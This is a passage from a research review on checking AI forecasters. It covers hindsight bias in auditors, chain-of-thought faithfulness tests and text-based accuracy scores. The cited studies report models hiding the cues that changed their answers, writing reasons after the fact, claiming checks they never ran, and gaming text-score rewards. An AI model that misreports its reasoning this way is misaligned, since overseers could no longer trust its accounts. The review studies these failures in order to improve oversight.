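The percentages are less reliable than this example because the auditor was told whether the event had happened before it judged whether each multiplier matched the factor's actual impact. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research going back to 1975 showing that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. It also cites signs of the same bias in language models that compared clinical timelines. An auditor with this bias could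 fault a sensible factor because an unlikely event happened, or approve a poor one because the forecast turned out well.

Even a perfect auditor can't judge a multiplier from one outcome. If an event has even odds and a factor correctly multiplies them by 1.5, the probability rises to only 60%. An auditor who marked directions purely by outcomes would therefore mark such multipliers wrong 40% of the time, even though they were perfectly chosen. The auditor here also considered how each factor had affected the share price, so 60% isn't a direct benchmark for the 73%, but the example does show that 100% is the wrong standard. The finding that multipliers were too strong has the same problem, because a factor that favored an outcome that didn't happen tends to look exaggerated in retrospect.

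The auditor also saw the agent's multipliers, justifications and final probability. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores influence language models that grade other models' work. It tested remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the influence. Hiding the agent's numbers until the auditor has made its own estimates is therefore probably safer than telling the auditor to ignore them.

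To measure the effect of hindsight on an audit, one could give the same records to two copies of the auditor and tell only one of them the outcomes. Any consistent difference in their verdicts would come from that knowledge. The auditor without the outcomes would be limited to sources from before the forecast, which is another reason to store the sources as they were when retrieved.

With enough resolved forecasts, the multipliers can be tested without any auditor, by fitting a single number k to the stored values:

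log-odds of the event = log-odds of p₀ + k × Σ ln(LR)

If the multipliers are the right size on average, k will be close to 1. If k is 0.5, their logarithms are twice as large as they should be. Cao and colleagues made a simpler comparison and found that, for every model and benchmark, forecasts with the factors had better Brier scores than the base probabilities alone. This is stronger evidence that the factors helped than the auditor's 73%, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment after the event.

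### Why calculation helped here but not elsewhere

AuditForecast's results seem to conflict with Murphy's finding that a language model's own revisions beat explicit Bayesian updating. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Murphy's calculation started from the market price if there was one, and otherwise from 50%. AuditForecast calculates a base probability for each question, which accounts for most of its accuracy on financial questions. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone had a Brier score of 0.0980, and adding the factors improved it only to 0.0938. Two specialized time-series models scored about 0.124.

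*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It had a language model examine each piece of evidence without seeing the rest and label how strongly that piece supported or opposed each possible answer. A fixed table converted the labels into likelihoods, and a program combined these with a starting probability, using only one item from each group that shared a source. The program could also remove any item and recompute the forecast, which shows exactly how much that item contributed.

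On 60 tasks, this method had a Brier score of 0.206 and an ECE of 0.088. A model that read the same evidence all at once scored 0.269 and 0.184. Without a starting probability, the method did worse than that model, at 0.281 and 0.213. But the starting probability doesn't explain the whole gain, because when Chen and colleagues gave it to the model that read everything at once, that model's Brier score improved only to 0.251. Leaving in several items from the same source raised the method's ECE to 0.158.

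These results may not fully apply to forecasting. Of the 347 tasks in the full benchmark, 190 came from tests of fact-finding, where one document can establish the answer. News about a future event is seldom that conclusive. The calculation also improved the Brier score for only three of the five models across the full benchmark.

How the systems divide the evidence may also matter, because it is easier to estimate the effect of one clear development than of a page of mixed search results. Murphy's program used a ratio for every search step, and each step returned an average of 7,571 characters of text, often from several pages. Chen and colleagues' model judged single items, while AuditForecast keeps only a few factors that have passed its checks.

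AuditForecast's multipliers are also less independent of the model's overall judgment than they appear in the formula. Murphy's model rated the evidence in separate requests, but in AuditForecast a single agent reads everything, sets the multipliers and reports the result. It can therefore choose multipliers that produce the probability it would have given without them. The calculation would then mostly record the model's overall judgment, which is the method that won in Murphy's test. Checking the arithmetic can't show whether the factors determined the forecast, because the arithmetic would be correct either way.

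## Whether the written reasons are the ones that produced the number

A model can justify a number it reached in another way even more easily with ordinary prose than with likelihood ratios it chooses itself. For example, it can arrive at 70% and then write three paragraphs of reasons that would fit 60% or 80% equally well.

### Reasons for a number that already exists

Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and explanations of a given conclusion are a common kind of text. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a prompt that elicits after-the-fact reasoning by giving a model the correct answer and asking for convincing steps that lead to it. Models can also produce such reasoning without being asked. A forecasting prompt may contain a market price, a user's opinion or an earlier forecast, and any of these can affect the probability without appearing in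 the reasons.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when some of it goes straight to the answer. A model can use both routes at once, so faithfulness is a matter of degree. *RFEval* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of faithfulness. Its test checks whether the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, and whether changing the reasoning changes what the model writes next.

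Auditing a model's written reasons can fail if those reasons didn't produce the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts 36% because its prompt includes a market price of 36%, but its written reasons cite a base rate of 40% and a recent poll. An auditor finds that the true base rate is 25%. Correcting the base rate should lower the forecast, but the forecast stays at 36% because the model didn't use the base rate to produce it. If the auditor had instead confirmed both the base rate and the poll, they would not have noticed that the market price might be outdated.

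A rationale's persuasiveness is not evidence that its reasons produced the forecast. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and language models rated how plausible an answer was, then saw reasons for it, against it or both. The reasons shifted their ratings in either direction, and opposing reasons had the larger effect.

### Adding a cue

In the most common test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model the same question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether the cue appears in the reasoning trace as a reason.

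Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training led models to exploit cues for higher rewards, they acknowledged this in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Five kinds of written cue changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and a judge model found an acknowledgment of the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size. It was 79.4% for cues presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% for cues presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. That low rate is a concern for forecasting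 because an agent revising a forecast often sees its previous one.

These results don't show that models have become much more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, and Young attributes the difference from 39% to more explicit cues, a looser criterion and possible changes to the model. The scoring method also makes a large difference, because a response can mention a cue without stating that the model relied on it. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the judge model found an acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases, while a method that counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining responses to three other judges found one in 97.3%.

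Some switches may also be due to chance, and then the model has no influence to acknowledge. The cue about an earlier conversation changed the answer in only about 11% of runs. If a model answered 10% of questions differently on a second attempt, and a third of those new answers happened to match the cue, chance would explain almost a third of the apparent influence. Young used settings meant to make answers repeatable, so the true share is probably smaller. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, because the model is unlikely to give the cued wrong answer by chance.

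A justification record that keeps only the explanation in the final answer would lose most of these acknowledgments. By a rough keyword count, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces in Young's study but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Cues from tools, and no cues at all

Forecasting agents get much of their information from searches rather than from the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on topics with two opposing sides, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. They put the same cue about which side the user preferred either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and counted how often the reasoning trace included a decision to tailor the answer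 to the user.

Among answers that matched the preference, this rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower for tool output in every model. It was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from emails or browsing history instead of reading it in a summary. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two locations by at most 7 percentage points.

The models had only two sides to choose from, so some answers would match the user's preference by chance. If cues from tools influenced the models less, a larger share of the tool cases would be chance matches, which would exaggerate the gap. The test was also about deference to a user, which a model may be less likely to mention than the influence of a news report.

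Unfaithful reasoning can appear without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of it, in which a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. Models trained for extended reasoning did better but were still not entirely faithful. A forecast user can check for such contradictions by asking about an event and its opposite separately, as OptimismBench did. If the two probabilities add up to 120%, at least one set of reasons supports a number that is too high.

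### Removing or inserting evidence

Changing the evidence is a more direct test for forecasts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast from news articles in its prompt. They removed one article at a time and compared the new probability and reasoning with those from the full prompt. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the average probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does from run to run.

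In these 107 cases, the article seems to have affected the number but not the text, though some may be noise because each average came from only three runs. If single runs had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, two such averages would differ by more than five points about 35% of the time even with identical prompts, which is the same as the share of removals that counted as influential. More runs per prompt would show how many of the effects were real.

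The results were more encouraging when the researchers inserted false evidence. They added a misleading article written by another model to the evidence for 489 questions. The forecaster followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, followed it without mentioning it on 2.5%, and mentioned it but did not follow it on 14.7%. An auditor who checked the sources could therefore have caught most of the bad forecasts. The difference between the two tests may be partly because a single striking article is easier to cite than one of several that support the same point.

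Sarfati and colleagues also propose using a probe of the model's activations as a "lie detector". Its reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases, but anyone can see that movement by comparing the two forecasts. For a single forecast, the probe gives a second estimate of confidence but doesn't show what produced the first.

### Changing a step or skipping the reasoning

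If the steps in a reasoning trace produce the answer, changing one of them should change the answer predictably. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen models chains of lookups among invented words, where the result of each lookup determines the next. They replaced one result in a model's own trace and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B then gave the answer implied by the replacement 88.2% of the time.

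A model might follow an altered trace because it rereads the text, even if its original answer came from elsewhere. So the researchers also left the text unchanged and replaced only the activations at that step. This produced the implied answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at a random position. They conclude that tests based on editing text give an upper limit on faithfulness. But part of the gap may come from the method, because replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

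In Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of the activation test fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so this smaller model's written steps mattered less as the problems got longer.

A model can forecast without writing any reasons, whereas it is hard to complete a lookup chain without the intermediate results. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by making a larger version of their forecaster answer immediately after an empty reasoning section. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same as after full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and no consistent shift up or down. On 67% of questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. On a set of less familiar questions from early 2026, the correlation was 0.78 and the match rate was 56%.

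The written reasons may still describe real influences on the number, since the model read the same articles in both conditions. But a number that barely changes when the reasons are absent can't be evidence that they produced it.

### Working out the answer from the trace

An auditor can also hide the final answer and try to derive it from the trace. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, did this with traces from models counting long rows of identical items. In 434 of 697 traces from failed attempts (62%), a reader could not derive the answer from the visible reasoning. In some traces, the model named a total before counting anything and then confirmed it. In others, it described careful checks that it had not carried out. One model said it had "performed multiple checks" and reported 36 items, but there were 37 and its trace contained no counting.

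Correct answers could be just as disconnected from the written reasoning. One model stopped counting at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was right. Of 80 correct answers on rows longer than the model could usually count, 30 included no actual count.

The 434 cases include traces that ended before the model had finished, and some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so a missing step doesn't always mean the model skipped it. Identical items are also unusually hard to keep track of in writing. The 62% is therefore not an estimate for forecasts, but the test is easy to adapt by giving several readers a forecast's record without its probability and asking them to estimate the number. The streaming forecast in the previous section would probably fail this test, because its 72% depended on a standard deviation missing from the record.

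### When a rationale pushes the number to an extreme

Reasons that do influence a probability can make it worse. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) tested models on predicting whether shoppers would respond to an offer. It measured the probability each model gave to the token "yes", either immediately or after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning. The most extreme result came from a model trained to write a rationale before each decision. For grocery coupons, 87% of the probabilities it gave after writing a rationale were below 2% or above 98%, although shoppers used about 20% of the coupons.

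When a probability is read from a model's token probabilities after it has reasoned, the verdict largely follows from the text just before it. That rationale can also leave out the best evidence. When a model predicted whether shoppers would use a coupon and answered immediately, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the customer had used coupons before. When it wrote a rationale first, the correlation was 0.31, and only 17% of the rationales mentioned that history. The chance that it ranked a shopper who used the coupon above one who didn't fell from 72.1% to 58.4%.

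Ranking was worse after a rationale in 12 of 13 comparisons. Calibration sometimes improved, because the immediate probabilities could also be badly wrong. Another model initially gave the same coupons an average probability of 76%. Writing a rationale first improved its Brier score from 0.469 to 0.219, but always stating the base rate would have scored 0.159. The model scored 0.149 when asked for a percentage before any verdict or rationale.

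The 87% figure applies to token probabilities from a model trained in a particular way, so it doesn't mean that most AI forecasters state extreme percentages after reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster stated almost the same confidence with and without reasoning. Kraisingkorn and colleagues recommend taking the probability first and writing the explanation afterwards. This prevents a bad argument from distorting the number, but it also means that the explanation played no part in producing it.

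### Hedging and internal confidence

Words such as "perhaps" and "wait" can make a reasoning trace look uncertain when the model is not. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. They scored each step's faithfulness as 1 minus the absolute difference between this rating and an estimate of the reasoning model's internal confidence.

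They used this method to compare Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the training made the model's answers sound more hesitant, lowering average decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, but internal confidence rose slightly on both measures used, from 0.84 to 0.89 and from 0.74 to 0.79. Prompts asking various reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully had almost no effect on their average scores.

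The result depends on how internal confidence is measured. Across traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with an estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with one based on whether the model would continue the same way again. Internal confidence can also be less accurate than the wording. On a set of very difficult questions, QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time. Its language scored 0.55 for decisiveness, while the three internal estimates ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, so matching its language to its internal confidence would have made it sound even more overconfident.

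### Checking whether cited passages support a claim

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, propose an automatic check for individual steps. The model writes each step as a claim, with the passages it relies on and a confidence level. A separate verifier model estimates the probability that the text supports the claim, once with the full text and once with the cited passages blanked out. The check then compares two distances from the blanked-out estimate:

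support provided = D(probability with the passages, probability without them)

support required = D(stated confidence, probability without them)

D(a, b) = a ln(a / b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The check flags a step if the passages provide less support than the step's stated confidence requires. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a strike has closed a port, and cites one article. The verifier gives the claim a 70% probability with the article and 20% without it. The article provides support of 0.58, but 90% confidence requires 1.15, so the check flags the step.

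When the stated confidence and the verifier's probability with the passages are both above the blanked-out estimate, as in this case, that estimate doesn't affect the verdict. The check flags a step exactly when the verifier's probability with the passages is below the stated confidence. If the verifier rates a claim at 85% without the article and 90% with it, a stated confidence of 88% passes, although the article adds very little. The check also ignores the direction of the change, so strong evidence against a claim can count as support. The method relies on a separate label from the verifier to catch contradictions.

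Karim and colleagues tested the check with a fixed target of 75%. On the harder of two artificial lookup tasks, answers were right 99.5% of the time when their traces passed and 63.7% when they didn't. On a reading comprehension test, the figures were 83.3% and 61.5%, but only 21.1% of 369 traces passed. The check therefore flagged about 112 of the 125 wrong answers, along with about 179 of the 244 right ones. Some of those 179 may have unsupported steps in their traces, so they aren't necessarily all false alarms, but an auditor would still have to examine almost four-fifths of the traces.

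A passed step means only that the verifier found enough support for the claim. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could assemble well-supported steps after reaching its answer. The method also works better for a forecast's factual claims than for its final probability, since an article can show that a port has closed but rarely that it will reopen by March.

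### Claims that can be checked whatever caused the answer

An unfaithful trace can still be useful. Readers can check whether a cited article contains the reported fact and whether a base rate is right, even if the model used neither. In the Apple forecast, for example, they can see from the prices and multipliers alone that market news was counted twice. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning traces can help people monitor models even when the traces don't fully reflect the internal computation.

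Kraisingkorn and colleagues found direct evidence for this when preparing training data. They gave a model the outcomes and had it write rationales after the fact. For shoppers who had not acted, about half of the drafts cited a false disqualifying detail. Requiring every cited fact to appear in the prompt removed these errors.

Such checks work only on what the record contains.

| Error | Can checking the written claims find it? | What else could find it |
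|---|---|---|
| A source is invented or misreported | Yes, if the source is available | |
| A calculation or base rate is wrong | Yes, if the record includes the inputs | |
| Important evidence is missing | No | An independent search |
| A market price or user's opinion influenced the number but isn't mentioned | No | Running the forecast again without it |
| The reasons don't lead to the stated number | Sometimes | Hiding the number and deriving it from the record |
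| True evidence has too much or too little weight | Rarely | Comparing stored weights with many outcomes |

Finding a false claim also doesn't show how to correct the forecast. If the model cited a wrong base rate only to explain a probability it had already chosen, correcting the base rate may leave the probability unchanged. An auditor can test this by having the model forecast several times with each base rate and comparing the average probabilities.

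## What the text of a justification reveals about a forecast's accuracy

A rationale may help predict whether a forecast is good even if it didn't produce the probability. Careful forecasters may also write careful explanations, so the text may contain clues about the forecast's accuracy. A program that detected those clues could flag weak forecasts as soon as they arrived, whereas the audit of AuditForecast's factors had to wait for the outcomes.

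### Sixty reasoning patterns

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested this idea on human forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used only yes-or-no questions and kept each person's first rationale on each question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words.

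The researchers described 60 reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, "statistical reasoning" means using past events or data to inform the forecast, and "simplification bias" means oversimplifying a complex situation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every rationale on every pattern, giving 0 for no evidence, 1 for some and 2 for clear evidence. The researchers excluded ten patterns that were too rare to use and combined the remaining ratings into one text score with a regression. They then tested the score on rationales held back from the fitting.

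They measured the accuracy of a single forecast against the crowd:

accuracy = crowd's squared error − forecaster's squared error

The crowd's forecast is the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people. The researchers also averaged accuracy over a season's questions for people who had written at least ten qualifying rationales that season.

The text score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. For older text-analysis methods, which rely on features such as word categories, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. Of the 23 individual patterns that were clearly related to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 had the predicted direction. Forecasts tended to be less accurate when the rationale showed extreme confidence or confirmation bias, and more accurate when it matched the stated probability well.

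GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, so the researchers applied the same score, without refitting it, to 42,809 rationales from a later study. Those questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.46, so leaked outcomes can't explain most of the original result.

Some of GPT-4o's advantage over older methods may come from the probability rather than the text. Its prompt included both the forecast and the rationale, so it could recognize extreme confidence from a forecast of 99% alone. The older methods analyzed only the words. Scoring the same rationales with the forecast hidden would show how much the text contributes by itself.

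### What a correlation of 0.19 means

The square of 0.19 is 0.036, so the text score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts. Suppose someone picks two forecasts at random and guesses that the one with the higher text score is more accurate. If scores and accuracy followed a normal distribution, the chance of being right would be

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.19, this is 56%, barely above chance. For two forecasters, with a correlation of 0.51, it is 67%.

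Luck partly explains why the figure for single forecasts is so low. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster says 80% and the crowd says 60%. If the event happens, the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.12. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses by 0.28. The better forecast therefore looks worse one time in five, and nobody could predict when by reading the rationale. Averaging over a season removes much of this luck.

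A forecaster's past accuracy was also a poor predictor of how accurate a single forecast would be. When Karvetski and colleagues used one season's data to predict accuracy in the next, past accuracy had an average correlation of 0.13, slightly lower than the text score's 0.16. Past accuracy was clearly better at predicting which forecasters would do well, at 0.70 compared with 0.55 for the text score. The text score is therefore most useful when a forecaster has no track record.

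### Better at finding weak forecasts

The researchers also sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by text score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A very low text score is therefore a reason to examine a forecast more closely, but high scores hardly help distinguish good forecasts from excellent ones. For forecasters, as opposed to individual forecasts, the score was informative over more of the range, though accuracy again differed most among the lowest scores.

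This limits how much the text score can improve a crowd forecast. Of the 30 forecasts on each question, keeping only the 10 or 20 with the best text scores barely improved the median, which already limits the influence of a few bad forecasts. Selecting forecasts from people with high average text scores or good past accuracy helped more.

### Ratings by people

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. Participants in the later study rated one another's rationales for how helpful they were in updating a forecast. The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy.

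| Rationales | Measure | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, full sample | Text score | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| | Older text methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Tournament, rated by people | Text score | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Later study | Text score | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The tournament raters seem to have rewarded length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of a rationale's word count, even though length had almost no relationship to the accuracy of single forecasts. The raters generally favored the right features but gave them the wrong weight. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a bad forecast, yet it had almost no effect on ratings once the researchers accounted for the other patterns. The raters also disagreed with one another. Two people's ratings of the same rationales had an average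 correlation of 0.33.

The tournament comparison is unfair to the human raters, because they saw only the rationale while GPT-4o also saw the probability. In the later study, human ratings were slightly better than the text score at identifying which individual forecasts were accurate. The text score was better at identifying accurate forecasters in both datasets, although the difference in the tournament could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

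### Rationales written by AI

People wrote all of these rationales. A person's vague explanation may be a sign that they spent little time on the question, but a language model can write fluent, organized text about a subject it has no information about. The correlations may therefore be much weaker for AI forecasts.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares the reasoning of five AI forecasters. A judge model scored them from 1 to 5 on their use of sources and evidence, how well they combined the evidence, whether the prediction followed from the reasoning, and how they handled uncertainty. GPT-5 had the highest average score (3.88) and the best Brier score, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest average (2.68) and the worst Brier score. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came second for reasoning and fourth for accuracy. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the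 time. The middle three models' average reasoning scores were also within 0.16 of each other, too close to rank them reliably.

*TRACE* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.741, between accuracy and a score for whether AI reasoning contains the parts of a sound argument. Each of its 273 data points is one model's average on one benchmark, so the correlation is of little use for judging whether a particular answer is right. Averaging removes luck, as it did for the human forecasters, and easier benchmarks may produce both tidier reasoning and more correct answers.

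The football forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena* could support a more direct test. A model that didn't know the results labeled 1,456 AI-written rationales for whether they mentioned betting odds, injuries, recent form and other kinds of evidence. The researchers used the labels to describe the rationales and didn't test whether the labels predict accuracy, but anyone could do so with the published forecasts and results. The test would have less statistical power than the number of rationales suggests, because they cover only 104 matches and the seven forecasting models gave very similar probabilities.

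Testing whether a justification's text predicts accuracy requires questions whose answers the models can't already know. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examined forecasts by models told to ignore anything they knew from after a certain date. Models trained for extended reasoning wrote the cleanest reasoning traces, but their results differed most from those of models that lacked the knowledge. In a test on past events, leaked answers could therefore come with both tidy reasoning and high accuracy, which would make a score based on the text look more useful than it is.

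### Programs that check reasoning steps

A program can check whether a forecaster followed a required procedure without judging the quality of the explanation. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write its reasoning as a series of named steps, each with inputs and outputs. The model calculated medical scores from patients' notes, either by adding up points from a list of rules or by using a formula. The researchers then wrote short programs to look for errors in the written reasoning.

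| Task | Check | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Data looked up for every rule | 13.4% | 22% | 47% |
| Rules | Points added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Result formatted properly | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

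Accuracy was 22 to 26 percentage points lower in traces with a skipped rule or wrongly added points. Almost half the traces failed the arithmetic check on formulas, yet their answers were right as often as the others. The benchmark accepts numerical answers within a tolerance, while the check required exact equality, so a trace could fail because of harmless rounding.

On the rule-based tasks, more than half of the answers that passed a check were still wrong. The check on adding points caught only about 27% of the wrong answers, as calculated from the published percentages. The errors it missed could include a misread patient note, which a program can't detect if it looks only at the structure of a trace.

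The researchers also tested whether traces with unusual sequences of steps were more often wrong, a check that doesn't require anyone to write rules for each task. In one version, their model was right 32% of the time on the least typical third of rule-based traces and 57% of the time on the most typical third. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the same tasks, the more typical traces were somewhat less accurate, though this may be chance. A check that works for one forecaster therefore needs to be tested again on another.

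Most forecasts have no list of rules to follow, but some formats require certain steps. For example, a program could confirm that an AuditForecast record contains a scope check for every factor. Only a comparison with many outcomes would show whether omitting a scope check leads to worse forecasts, and the arithmetic result is a reason not to assume that it does.

### Explanations that mislead model judges

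A plausible rationale may make a language model more lenient when it judges forecasts. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this leniency in 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. The models judged the same answers with and without explanations, so any difference in their judgments came from the explanations.

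The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation. An ordinary justification reduced the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 13.8. Arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective, reducing it by 12.5 points. Even on easy questions that the judges could usually answer themselves, persuasive arguments reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

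Explanations also reduced the share of correct answers that the judges rejected, from 23.3% to about 12%. On average, explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer but did not clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone looking only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

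If rationales make a judge more accepting in general, they do more harm when the judge approves forecasts than when it ranks them. When every rationale raises a forecast's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more bad forecasts pass a fixed threshold. The problem could be worse for forecasts than for images, because an image judge can compare the explanation with the picture, while a forecast judge has no outcome to compare it with until the event resolves.

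Judges rejected more wrong answers on average when asked to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first, but the effect varied by model. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B. Anyone using such a judge would need to test the instruction on examples with known errors.

### TRUST and the limits of ten problems

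Dividing the work among several auditors might make a mistaken judgment less damaging. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that breaks a reasoning trace into small parts and sends each one to a program, a language model or a person. In one experiment, 15 doctoral students in computer science audited reasoning traces for ten school mathematics problems within this system. The system achieved an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people working without it. F1 combines the share of errors that an auditor finds with the share of its error reports that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

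With so few problems, one or two verdicts could account for that difference. If five traces contained errors, an auditor that found four with no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.89, while one that found three would have 0.75. The system's score also depended heavily on how it divided the traces. Versions that used random or fixed-length pieces scored only 0.40, below most of the single-model auditors.

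Results were less impressive in larger tests without people. On 200 exam questions, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, versus 68.7% for a majority vote of models. On another 200 questions, it was right 34.1% of the time, versus 60.9% for the best single model, although that model strongly favored its own reasoning. None of these tests involved forecasts, so they provide little evidence that the system would find errors in a forecast.

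### When the score becomes a reward

A text score that works as a screening tool may stop working if developers train forecasters to raise it. The tournament participants weren't writing to score well with GPT-4o, so a careless rationale could be a sign of a poorly considered forecast. A model trained on the score can learn to mention a base rate, add a counterargument and avoid absolute language without making its forecasts more accurate. If developers used human ratings instead, the easiest way for a model to raise its score might be to write longer rationales.

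Adding the text score to an accuracy reward doesn't necessarily distort the forecast. Suppose the reward is

R = −(p − y)² + w × text score

p is the stated probability, y is the outcome, and w is the weight on the text score. If the text score doesn't depend on p, the model still gets its best expected score by stating its actual probability estimate. But the scoring also rewards making every rationale look good, including those for the model's worst forecasts, so the text score becomes less useful for finding those forecasts.

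The probability itself can suffer if the scorer sees it, as GPT-4o did. Suppose the scorer penalizes confidence by subtracting 0.1 × (p − 0.5) from the reward for forecasts above 50%. If the model believes the true probability is q, its expected reward is

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)² − 0.1(p − 0.5)

This is highest when p = q − 0.05, so a model that assigns an event a 95% probability scores best by reporting 90%. Training with this scorer would have taught the model to hedge even when its confidence was justified.

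Training also pushes rationales toward the top of the scale, where Karvetski and colleagues found the text score least predictive of accuracy. Their results are correlations, so they don't show that writing in a particular way improves a forecast. In a randomized part of the tournament, training people in probability raised their scores for statistical reasoning and use of facts. So good training can change the text, but rewarding the text may not produce the same skill.

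*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model can learn to write reasoning that satisfies a reward but is still unfaithful, because it justifies an answer the model had already chosen. *TRACE* proposes using its argument score as a training reward, which creates this risk even if the training also improves accuracy.

Rewarding a model for how well its forecasts match outcomes is safer than rewarding it for its text score, but the choice of reward still matters. Turtel and colleagues found that five proper scoring rules led to different combinations of bias, information and noise in a model's forecasts, even though all five favor honest probabilities. A text score isn't guaranteed to favor honest probabilities, so developers could keep it out of training and use it only to choose which forecasts to examine. To measure the effect of gaming, they could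 train two copies of a forecaster on outcomes, also reward one of them for its text score, and compare how well the score predicts each copy's accuracy on new questions.

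## Whether people catch more errors when they see the reasoning

When a program flags a suspicious forecast, a person still has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. Showing that person the model's reasoning might help, but researchers have tested this mostly on puzzles and factual questions with known answers, and very little on forecasts.

### Six formats for the same reasoning

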